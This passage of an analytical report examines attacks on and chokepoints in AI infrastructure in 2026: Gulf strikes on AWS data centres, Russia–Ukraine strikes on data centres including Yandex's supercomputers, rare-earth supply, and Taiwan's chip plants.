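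Meanwhile, the owners and managers have put much of their effort into lawsuits. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and Zhang for $2 billion, according to Wingtech. In China, Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia entities and managers, and a court has frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, as Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) reports. Wingtech also wants $8 billion from the Dutch government, though legal experts doubt it will get that much.

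Wingtech says the officials whom the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia proposed a formal split, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese business and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials say they are not currently trying to divide the company, but on 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court allowed them to sound out investors. The court also ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech is appealing and says the ruling has no legal force in China.

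Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. People in the industry told Yicai Global that other makers of power chips had expanded this year, partly because AI had raised demand and probably also because they had taken customers from Nexperia's Chinese business.

### How long a mineral chokepoint lasts

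In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim, and Japanese buyers reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. The disruption lasted about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and later studies of trade records question whether shipments stopped completely, but the Japanese government still took the disruption as a warning.

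Japan then got about 90 per cent of its rare earths from China. It paid for stockpiles, recycling and designs that used less of the metals, and in 2011 it backed a $250 million investment in the Australian mining company Lynas. By about 2020 China's share had fallen to roughly 60 per cent, an average drop of three percentage points a year. Japan stayed almost wholly dependent on China for dysprosium and terbium for longer, so the overall share makes it look safer than it was. In November 2026 Japan still faced Chinese restrictions on rare earths, with no sign of relief, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

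Lynas could start producing quickly because it already had a mine. Its refinery in Malaysia began production in 2013, about two years after the Japanese investment, whereas developing a mine from a new discovery commonly takes more than a decade. Unstable prices are another obstacle. Rare-earth prices soared after 2010 and then collapsed, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China can therefore defend its position by selling cheaply as well as by withholding supplies, unless governments keep supporting higher-cost producers.

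The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that China weakens its power over rare earths each time it uses that power, and points out that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths. Japan's experience supports this argument but suggests that the weakening takes many years. The gallium controls have weakened China's position even less so far, since China still produces nearly all the world's primary gallium.

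If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about sixfold in the two years that Lynas needed to open its refinery. American companies cannot wait for new mines if China reimposes its ban in January 2027, but they can build up stocks while the truce lasts. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a two-year reserve would be cheap compared with the data centres it would protect.

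## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same day. UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The strikes interrupted banking and other services, and in September AWS gave up trying to recover some of its customers' data. The strikes had little effect on American AI capacity, but they led the UAE to rethink one of the largest AI sites planned outside the United States.

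### The attacks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states the same day. Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power in a statement quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The water used to put out the fires did further damage in some places.

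It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. AWS said a drone had landed nearby, and *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a strike close by. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that the drone may have narrowly missed the data centre or been meant for something else. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), but Iran had an obvious motive to present an accident as a success.

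RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the two UAE sites, because Shahed drones can easily hit a building that big and Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely. This does not mean data centres were a priority. A Georgia Tech researcher notes that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. He suggests that Iran may have struck the data centres because they were easy targets.

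Iran later attacked Amazon's Bahrain sites more openly. The Financial Times reported a drone strike on one of them on 1 April. Iran then said it had fired missiles at two, in Zallaq and Askar, because Amazon supported American military operations. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at both.

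### Lost services and lost data

AWS divides its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centres, and the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometres apart. A customer who spreads work across zones can usually keep operating if one fails. But *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

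This arrangement works better against accidents than against attacks. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, at least two would fail in the same month only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But an attacker can target several zones on the same night, so the failures are no longer independent.

The outages affected banks, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Services in the UAE were still disrupted on 11 March. Customers elsewhere noticed little, whereas some of AWS's past software faults had caused outages around the world.

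AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions. Most of those in Bahrain had done so by April, when a second zone failed and the whole region went offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The March damage had given them some weeks' warning, and many more would presumably have lost data if both zones had failed on the first night.

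On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. The Council on Foreign Relations understates the loss when it describes it as data held only at two facilities, because a zone can contain several data centres and the damage in Bahrain covered more than one zone. AWS said it was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing equipment there. It promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027 but gave no date for reopening either region.

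Six months is much longer than the ten days it took to get the German fuel plant at Leuna partly working again after its first bombing in 1944. However, Germany urgently needed Leuna's petrol, while AWS could serve its customers from elsewhere and had good reason not to install expensive equipment within range of Iranian missiles. AWS lost buildings and servers but probably kept much of the business, since it was helping customers move to its sites in other countries.

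Customers may still be reluctant to return. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no cloud company can promise them there won't be another attack, and that the cost of insuring data centres in the Gulf has risen. RUSI sees a problem for governments that want their country's data kept inside its borders, because the customers who could move their data abroad coped best.

### Whether the sites served the American military

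Iran said the data centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. AWS is one of four companies on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Kahn reports that the American military uses AWS to run Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. None of this shows that the military was using the data centres that Iran hit.

American procurement rules make it less likely that the Gulf sites held American military data. Under *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, cloud companies must keep the government's data on American territory or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises another location. The Gulf sites were not on American bases, and Just Security knew of no such authorisation. It also doubted that the military would use them for its most sensitive operations.

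The rule does not exclude all military use of the sites. Just Security thinks any such use was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because armed forces often want computing close to the fighting to avoid the delay of sending data across the world. Other countries' forces, including those of the UAE and Bahrain, could also have used the sites without breaking an American rule. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the sites.

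RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and to make ordinary people feel the war. Both aims would make sense even if the sites had no military role. There is no evidence that the attacks weakened American military AI, if that was another aim. The Intercept (2026) reported that outsiders did not know whether the attacks had hindered any military's use of AI or cloud services.

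### Whether data centres are lawful targets

In an armed conflict, a state may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could easily meet both conditions. But Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a lawful target, because the particular site must serve the military or be expected to.

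On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. This is a serious problem for Iran, whose media said the strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the data centres. Just Security argues that an attacker must establish that role before attacking, and that it is unclear how a drone strike could reveal it.

The law is less settled where a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside it as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

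Suppose a hospital and an air force keep data in the same building. On the American view, damage to the hospital's servers would not count in itself, but patient deaths that the attacker could foresee would. On the Red Cross view, both would count. Inconvenience does not count under either view, so most of the known disruption in the UAE, such as trouble with banking apps, would carry little legal weight unless it led to physical harm.

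If the air force has a backup of its data, destroying one copy gains the attacker less. According to Just Security, the attack still offers a definite advantage but can justify less civilian harm. UNIDIR says lawyers should ignore backups when assessing the advantage.

In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, the lawyers Moffet and Travers (2026) call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They argue that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They want states to keep military and civilian data in separate buildings. Just Security also recommends separation where feasible, but says too little information is public for a definite verdict on the strikes.

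The strikes look unlawful on the evidence so far, because nobody has shown that the sites had a military use, and Iran apparently did not know of one. That conclusion would change if evidence of military use emerged and Iran turned out to have had it before the strikes. Nor does the conclusion mean that every data centre would be protected in a future war. A later article in Just Security rejects both the idea that serving civilians always makes a facility immune and the idea that any link to the military makes it a target.

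These rules would make it hard to justify bombing a rival's AI training site simply because its next model might be dangerous. According to Just Security, the site must have a current or planned military use, and having trained a military model in the past is not enough. The attacker would also need a lawful reason to use force at all, since the United Nations Charter prohibits it except in cases such as self-defence. A state that attacked in peacetime would probably start an armed conflict, as Iran did with the UAE and Bahrain.

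### Strikes on data centres in Tehran

Iran's own data centres also came under attack. The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike on 11 March had hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays much of the armed forces. An Iranian news agency, cited in CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026), confirmed a strike on a building linked to the bank but said the building was administrative. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before, so the outages do not establish whether the building held a data centre.

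The evidence is better for a strike on 6 April at Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran. The university's president wrote that an American-Israeli air strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data at its computing centre. A professor told visiting Associated Press journalists that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). He called the university purely academic, but Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities.

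The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to Iranian state media, the data centre supported the country's AI platform. If so, this strike was more closely connected to a country's AI capacity than the strikes on Amazon were. Iran would also find it harder than Amazon to replace what it lost, because American export controls bar it from buying advanced chips legally. The reports don't indicate how many AI chips the centre had, so the size of the setback is unknown.

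### Threats to Stargate UAE

On 31 March Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that the Revolutionary Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to choose assassination targets, and told the companies' employees to stay away from work. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, but the independently confirmed strikes in the Gulf all hit or damaged Amazon's sites.

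In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The video included a map of the site's location, which had not been public, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war.

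The threats continued after the fighting stopped. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that Iran could target data centres and AI facilities across the region if the conflict resumed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations reports an Iranian warning about undersea cables the same month. Attacks on cables would threaten the main remedy Amazon's customers used in March, which was to move their data elsewhere, because a bank with its data on another continent needs working cables to reach it.

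Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of Reuters' six sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains.

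The developer, the Emirati AI company G42, replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. This is compatible with the account from Reuters' sources, who expected the first phase to go ahead with some added protection and mostly described changes to later phases. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

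Splitting up the campus would make it more expensive, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first phase will connect the UAE's government agencies and businesses to advanced models. This use is inference, which splitting the campus would hardly affect. The UAE would lose more from the split if it wanted to train leading models itself.

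The first phase will cost $30 billion and draw one gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. In late October The National reported that it was unclear how far this work had progressed and that the later phases were still only planned. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it could also have held back for commercial reasons.

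The Gulf's AI plans have survived so far. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company announced a partnership on 2 November, but it concerns the use of AI in the oil business, so it is weak evidence about the campus. Two weeks later, the UAE's head of cyber security called data centres critical national infrastructure at a conference in Abu Dhabi, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all took part, which suggests that they still want business in the Gulf but is not evidence that they will pay for new buildings there.

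### American AI capacity and chip supplies

American AI lost little from the strikes. The damaged sites provided general cloud services to the region, and there is no evidence that any American developer trained its leading models there. Even a long delay to Stargate UAE would have a limited effect at first. If each Nvidia H100 chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site's first 200 megawatts would run about 140,000 of them. Their combined computing power would be less than 1 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Newer chips do more work for the same power, which might raise the share to 2 per cent.

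Nvidia could also sell those chips to customers elsewhere, but power would be harder to replace. American projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections, according to The National, while state-backed bodies in the UAE plan power stations together with much of the demand for their electricity. The full campus would use 5 gigawatts, 25 times as much as the first 200 megawatts. Iran could therefore do more harm to American AI by scaring companies away from the Gulf's electricity than by destroying the computers already there.

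The war also put chipmakers' supplies at risk, because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Qatar normally ships about 30 per cent of the world's helium through the strait, along with a large share of the liquefied natural gas that Taiwan uses to generate electricity. Chip plants use helium to cool wafers and cannot easily do without it. A long closure could have reduced chip production far from the fighting, though the dependence alone does not show that any plant cut output. Such a shortage would have been a poor way to harm a single rival, since Chinese and American companies both rely on chips and memory from East Asian plants.

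## Strikes on data centres and chip plants in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres in the autumn of 2026, with Russia striking first on 23 September. In October Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and others belonging to the bank Sberbank and the social media company VK. Most Russian online services recovered within weeks. AI chips would be much harder to replace, because sanctions stop Russia from buying them legally, but it is unclear whether Russia lost any. Ukraine had earlier bombed Russian chip plants, which make parts for weapons rather than AI.

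### Russia's attacks from 23 September

The first attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv that held network equipment for the internet provider UTELS. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports that about 100,000 households lost their connection. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports that by 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once. Russia's defence ministry said the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Many observers saw the attacks as part of a wider campaign against Ukraine's economy, because Russia was also hitting bridges, petrol stations and shopping centres.

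Ukraine had four years to prepare for the 2026 attacks. Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022 included government data centres, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by CEOBS, a British organisation that monitors the environmental effects of war. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let government data move to commercial clouds. Ukraine now keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm in 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). A Ukrainian official also described the country's internet as highly decentralised, though he expected local disruptions.

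### Ukraine's attacks in October

Reports give different dates for the Ukrainian attacks, mainly because several happened overnight. The outage at Sasovo began at about 1.31 a.m., so the attack that some accounts place on the night of 7 October happened on the 8th. The dates below follow an account of the recovery in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

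| Date | Place | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank |
| 18 October | Leningrad region | VK |

Later that month, drones damaged a finance ministry data centre that reportedly held Russia's tax databases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state*.

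The Yandex data centre at Sasovo was probably a target in its own right, since drones hit two more Yandex data centres within three days. At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit it. The site is on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Yandex has occupied part of the factory's former premises since 2014.

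Ukraine seems to have been retaliating for Russia's attacks rather than trying to win an AI race. Any damage to Russian AI may therefore have been a side effect, though the Sberbank site was intended partly as an AI centre. The site was still under construction, so Russia lost no working computers unless chips were already inside, but the attack delayed new computing capacity, which Russia is short of.

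### What stopped working, and for how long

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres but lost three in four days. Like Amazon's customers in the Gulf, it had prepared for accidents but not attacks. Card payments, taxi orders, food delivery and Yandex's voice assistant failed, as did online shops and supermarket services that ran on its cloud. Some courts postponed hearings. Taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message.

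Yandex restored its key services only towards the end of October. It had kept copies of users' personal files at several sites, and by 30 November it had restored access to 99.99 per cent of those files. Its cloud division admitted on 10 November that it could not recover 2.84 per cent of business customers' data because of "critical damage to equipment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

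Yandex also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which it says normally takes months. The newspaper Kommersant estimated that fully repairing the damaged sites would take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), while most experts interviewed by the Associated Press in October expected repairs to take months or even years. Services returned quickly because Yandex could run them on servers elsewhere while the damaged buildings stood empty.

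Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation found that Russian propaganda networks on social media recovered quickly from the strikes. Those aimed at foreign audiences were back in about 12 hours and those aimed at Ukrainians in two days, as UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers* reports. By 11 October the networks were posting more than before the first strike. President Zelensky had suggested that the strikes reduced their activity. A Ukrainian agency had no reason to play down a Ukrainian success, so the Center's finding is good evidence that light computing work can move to other hosts within hours.

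### Yandex's three supercomputers

Training large AI models is much harder to move. Yandex trains its language models, including YandexGPT, partly on three supercomputers called Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. The table combines their 2021 places on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, with figures from OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026).

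| Machine | Nvidia A100 chips | Rank, November 2021 | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | 1,592 | 19 | 107 |
| Galushkin | 1,088 | 36 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | 1,096 | 40 | 172 |

The machines dropped down the list because other countries built faster ones while sanctions made it hard for Yandex to upgrade. They still provide more than two-thirds of the measured performance of all Russian systems on the list. Their true share of Russia's AI compute is unknown, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and Yandex may have other accelerators.

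The three are small by international standards. Their 3,776 chips have about as much theoretical computing power as 1,200 Nvidia H100s. Two American sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

### Did the supercomputers survive?

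On 15 October the independent Russian science outlet T-invariant published interviews with four computing specialists, which Meduza published in English as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). All four were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Yandex cools its data centres with fans that draw outside air through filters and blow it across the servers. The specialists reasoned that during a fire these fans could carry soot into rooms that the flames never reach. Soot conducts electricity, so particles that settle between the closely spaced tracks on a circuit board can cause short circuits, and other combustion products can corrode the metal. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

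Yandex had begun installing liquid cooling in the summer of 2026. The specialists thought it would give better protection, but they doubted that Yandex had finished installing it at every site.

In its first statement, on 8 October, Yandex said it could not confirm that the equipment at Sasovo was repairable, according to Cyprus Mail. On 26 October the company announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would continue training language models. This was Yandex's first comment on their condition, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex gave no date for switching them back on, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three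 are independent of one another, so Yandex could install them in different places.

Both accounts are hard to check. The specialists drew their conclusions from the cooling system and do not seem to have examined the machines. Yandex has seen the machines but has reason to play down any damage, because it has shareholders and customers to reassure and the Russian government would be unlikely to welcome news that Ukraine had destroyed the country's best-known AI computers.

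The public evidence of damage is about whole sites, not individual servers. The Sasovo data centre caught fire and shut down completely, but only 336 of its tens of thousands of servers belonged to the two supercomputers there. The fire could have ruined many servers without reaching those 336, especially if they were in a separate hall, though soot would have spread more widely than flames. The recovery of most customer data does not show that the soot did little harm, because engineers can move a storage drive from a ruined server to a working one.

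News from November and December does not establish whether the three supercomputers still work. All three remain on the November Top500 list with unchanged performance figures, but a listing reflects a past test and does not show that a machine works today, as Antipov pointed out in the blog post *Суперкомпьютеры России* soon after the strikes. Yandex publicly described its recovery on 2 December. Vedomosti's summary covers files, cloud customers, payments and taxis but does not mention the supercomputers.

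A new performance test at the new sites would do much to settle the dispute, particularly if Yandex published the number of working chips. If Chervonenkis again reached 21.5 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) with 1,592 A100s, the specialists would have been wrong about it. A lower chip count would suggest that some had been lost. An inspection by an outside engineer would also help. A new version of YandexGPT would be weaker evidence, since Yandex could have trained it on other chips.

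For now it seems quite possible that the truth lies between the two accounts, with some servers ruined and most usable after cleaning. Either way, Yandex has lost time. The machines at Sasovo were idle for at least 18 days between the strike and the announcement, and a supercomputer in a new building needs power, cooling and fast connections between its chips before it can train anything.

### Strikes combined with sanctions

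If Yandex did lose the chips, the loss would be tiny compared with world production. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia takes about half an hour to produce as much computing power as all three machines contain, and Huawei takes half a day. An American company could replace the chips with a small order, but Russia cannot legally place one. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and American export controls forbid other companies from reselling its advanced chips there.

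The strike and the embargo reinforce each other. The embargo had already left Yandex relying on machines it began using in 2020 and 2021, and a strike could take away even those. Damaged buildings are also hard to replace. Only 15 to 20 per cent of the engineering equipment in Russian data centres is made in Russia, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*, and sanctions have made the rest harder to import.

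How quickly Yandex could replace the three machines depends on smuggling, for which there are no good figures. It would need 1,200 H100s. At 500 a year through intermediaries, that would take almost two and a half years, which fits the T-invariant specialists' estimate. At 5,000 a year, it would take three months. The 1,200 chips would cost about $48 million at an assumed black-market price of $40,000 each, which a company of Yandex's size could probably afford. Smugglers may have brought more than a hundred times that many chips into China in 2024 alone, so the specialists' estimate of "years" is plausible but far from certain.

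Power and space may limit Russia more than chips do. The sites that Ukraine hit accounted for about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, The Moscow Times reports, or roughly 200 megawatts of the 1.8-gigawatt national total given by Notizie.it. That is the sites' full capacity, not the amount the drones destroyed. The Moscow region and St Petersburg, which have about 80 per cent of the country's data centres, were together expected to add only 81 megawatts in 2026. At that rate, they would need about two and a half years to build as much capacity as the damaged sites had.

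Yandex's head of AI development had complained in 2025 that the company could not get enough electricity to expand. In September, before the strikes, Sberbank's chief executive said that Russian companies were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, which faced practically no limits on capacity, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*.

Those complaints are also the main reason to doubt that the strikes changed much. The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia was already behind the United States and China, by three to five years according to one Kremlin-aligned university, though it thinks the strikes will probably set Russia back further. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". That may be true of Yandex's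 ability to train its own models, but Russia as a whole was already far behind.

Russia can also make up for some of the loss with Chinese models, which Alibaba and others publish for anyone to download. Yandex has said that it started training one version of YandexGPT from Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one. Russia would become more dependent on China, contrary to President Putin's aim of "sovereign" AI, but its companies and armed forces would still have capable models. Chinese chips are a less promising substitute in the short term. Huawei could easily spare the equivalent of 1,200 H100s, but Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, and a Chinese company that supplied Russia would risk further American sanctions.

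The military effect is uncertain as well. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's military AI programmes have traditionally been separate from commercial ones, but they draw on some of the same computers, chips and specialists. A small model can run on a drone without a data centre but needs one for training. A few dozen accelerators may be enough for that, and Russia could find those even if it lost every Yandex supercomputer.

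### Ukraine's earlier strikes on chip plants

Ukraine had also attacked the factories that make Russia's own chips. The best-known target is Kremniy El in Bryansk, one of the country's largest makers of microelectronics, which Ukrainian officials say supplies parts for missiles and air defence systems. Drones struck it in October 2024 and again on 24 January 2025. After the second attack, the company said that six drones had damaged production buildings and a warehouse of finished goods, and that it had suspended work. The plant must therefore have been at least partly operating again three months after the first attack.

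These strikes had little bearing on AI. Russia has no developed production of the advanced processors that AI servers need, so destroying all of its chip plants would not reduce the number of A100 processors available to Yandex. The plants make transistors and simpler chips, which are adequate for many weapons, using techniques that the leading manufacturers introduced decades ago.

The effect on weapons is hard to measure. Russian missile production appears to have grown through 2025 despite the attacks, but it might have grown faster without them. Russia can cope much as Germany did after the raids on Schweinfurt, by using stocks of finished parts, changing designs and importing ordinary chips through third countries. Ukrainian investigators regularly find foreign chips in the wreckage of Russian missiles. A shortage of a specialised part that only Kremniy El makes could still hold up a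 particular weapon, but neither government has a reason to publish evidence of it.

Sanctions could also make it harder for Russian plants to recover from strikes. Western and Japanese toolmakers are barred from selling to Russia, so a plant that lost its main machines would have to buy second-hand or Chinese ones. Damage to a roof or a warehouse is much easier to repair. The lasting effect of the strikes therefore depends more on whether the drones broke the machines than on how many buildings they set on fire.

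### How both sides adapted

Russia's air defences could not protect the data centres. An analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too few systems for such a large country. Moving a battery to a data centre leaves an oil refinery or a factory more exposed, so Ukraine may gain from the threat of further strikes even without carrying them out. Ukraine has a similar problem, since the war with Iran used up many of the American interceptors it relies on.

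On 2 November Putin ordered private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for essential Russian services. Owners may use that capacity until a government commission requests it, and must then hand it over within 24 hours. Customers already occupy nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud capacity, and Moscow has only about 50 megawatts of unused data centre capacity, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). In an emergency the government would probably have to displace paying customers to use the reserved capacity.

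Officials are also considering underground data centres, which would cost about 40 per cent more to build. Sites in Siberia or the Urals would be farther from Ukraine and easier to supply with power, but they have slower network connections and fewer trained technicians.

Before October, Yandex had publicly named the towns where its supercomputers stood. It has since withheld their location and that of its new cloud zone. According to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026), Russia's digital development minister said that the company had moved key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more. Ukraine may now have to find these systems before it can attack them again, much as Iraq's nuclear programme became harder to find after Israel bombed Osirak.

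Some Russian companies are copying Ukraine's approach by looking for data-centre space abroad, mostly in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine is not at war with Kazakhstan and would be unlikely to bomb a data centre there. But Russia requires companies to store data in the country, and even temporary use of foreign sites under Putin's emergency scheme would need approval from the FSB, the Russian security service.

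## Proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades

In 2021 two American scholars suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded, so that conquest would bring China an economic crisis. The most important plants belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), on which both the United States and China depend. No government has publicly adopted the plan, but TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML can reportedly switch off the most advanced machines. Losing the plants would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because American companies get nearly all their accelerators from Taiwan, though China would probably still need years to catch up.

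### TSMC's position and what its plants need

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It earned a record 72.5 per cent of the world's revenue from this business in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover old and new kinds of chip and include TSMC's plants abroad. Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors range from 62 per cent to about 90 per cent, probably because they differ over which chips count as most advanced. The research group Bloomberg Economics bases the lower estimate on capacity up to 2024.

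TSMC's hold on AI accelerators is tighter. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving their accelerators to its three-nanometre process this year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). AI chips take up just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects their share to reach 86 per cent in 2027. It also expects demand to exceed the production lines' normal capacity.

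The plants would not run for long without ASML's engineers and spare parts for their lithography machines. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply other machines that chipmakers cannot replace, such as those that find tiny defects. TSMC also depends on China to some extent. It has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case China restricts exports, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

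### The "Broken Nest" proposal

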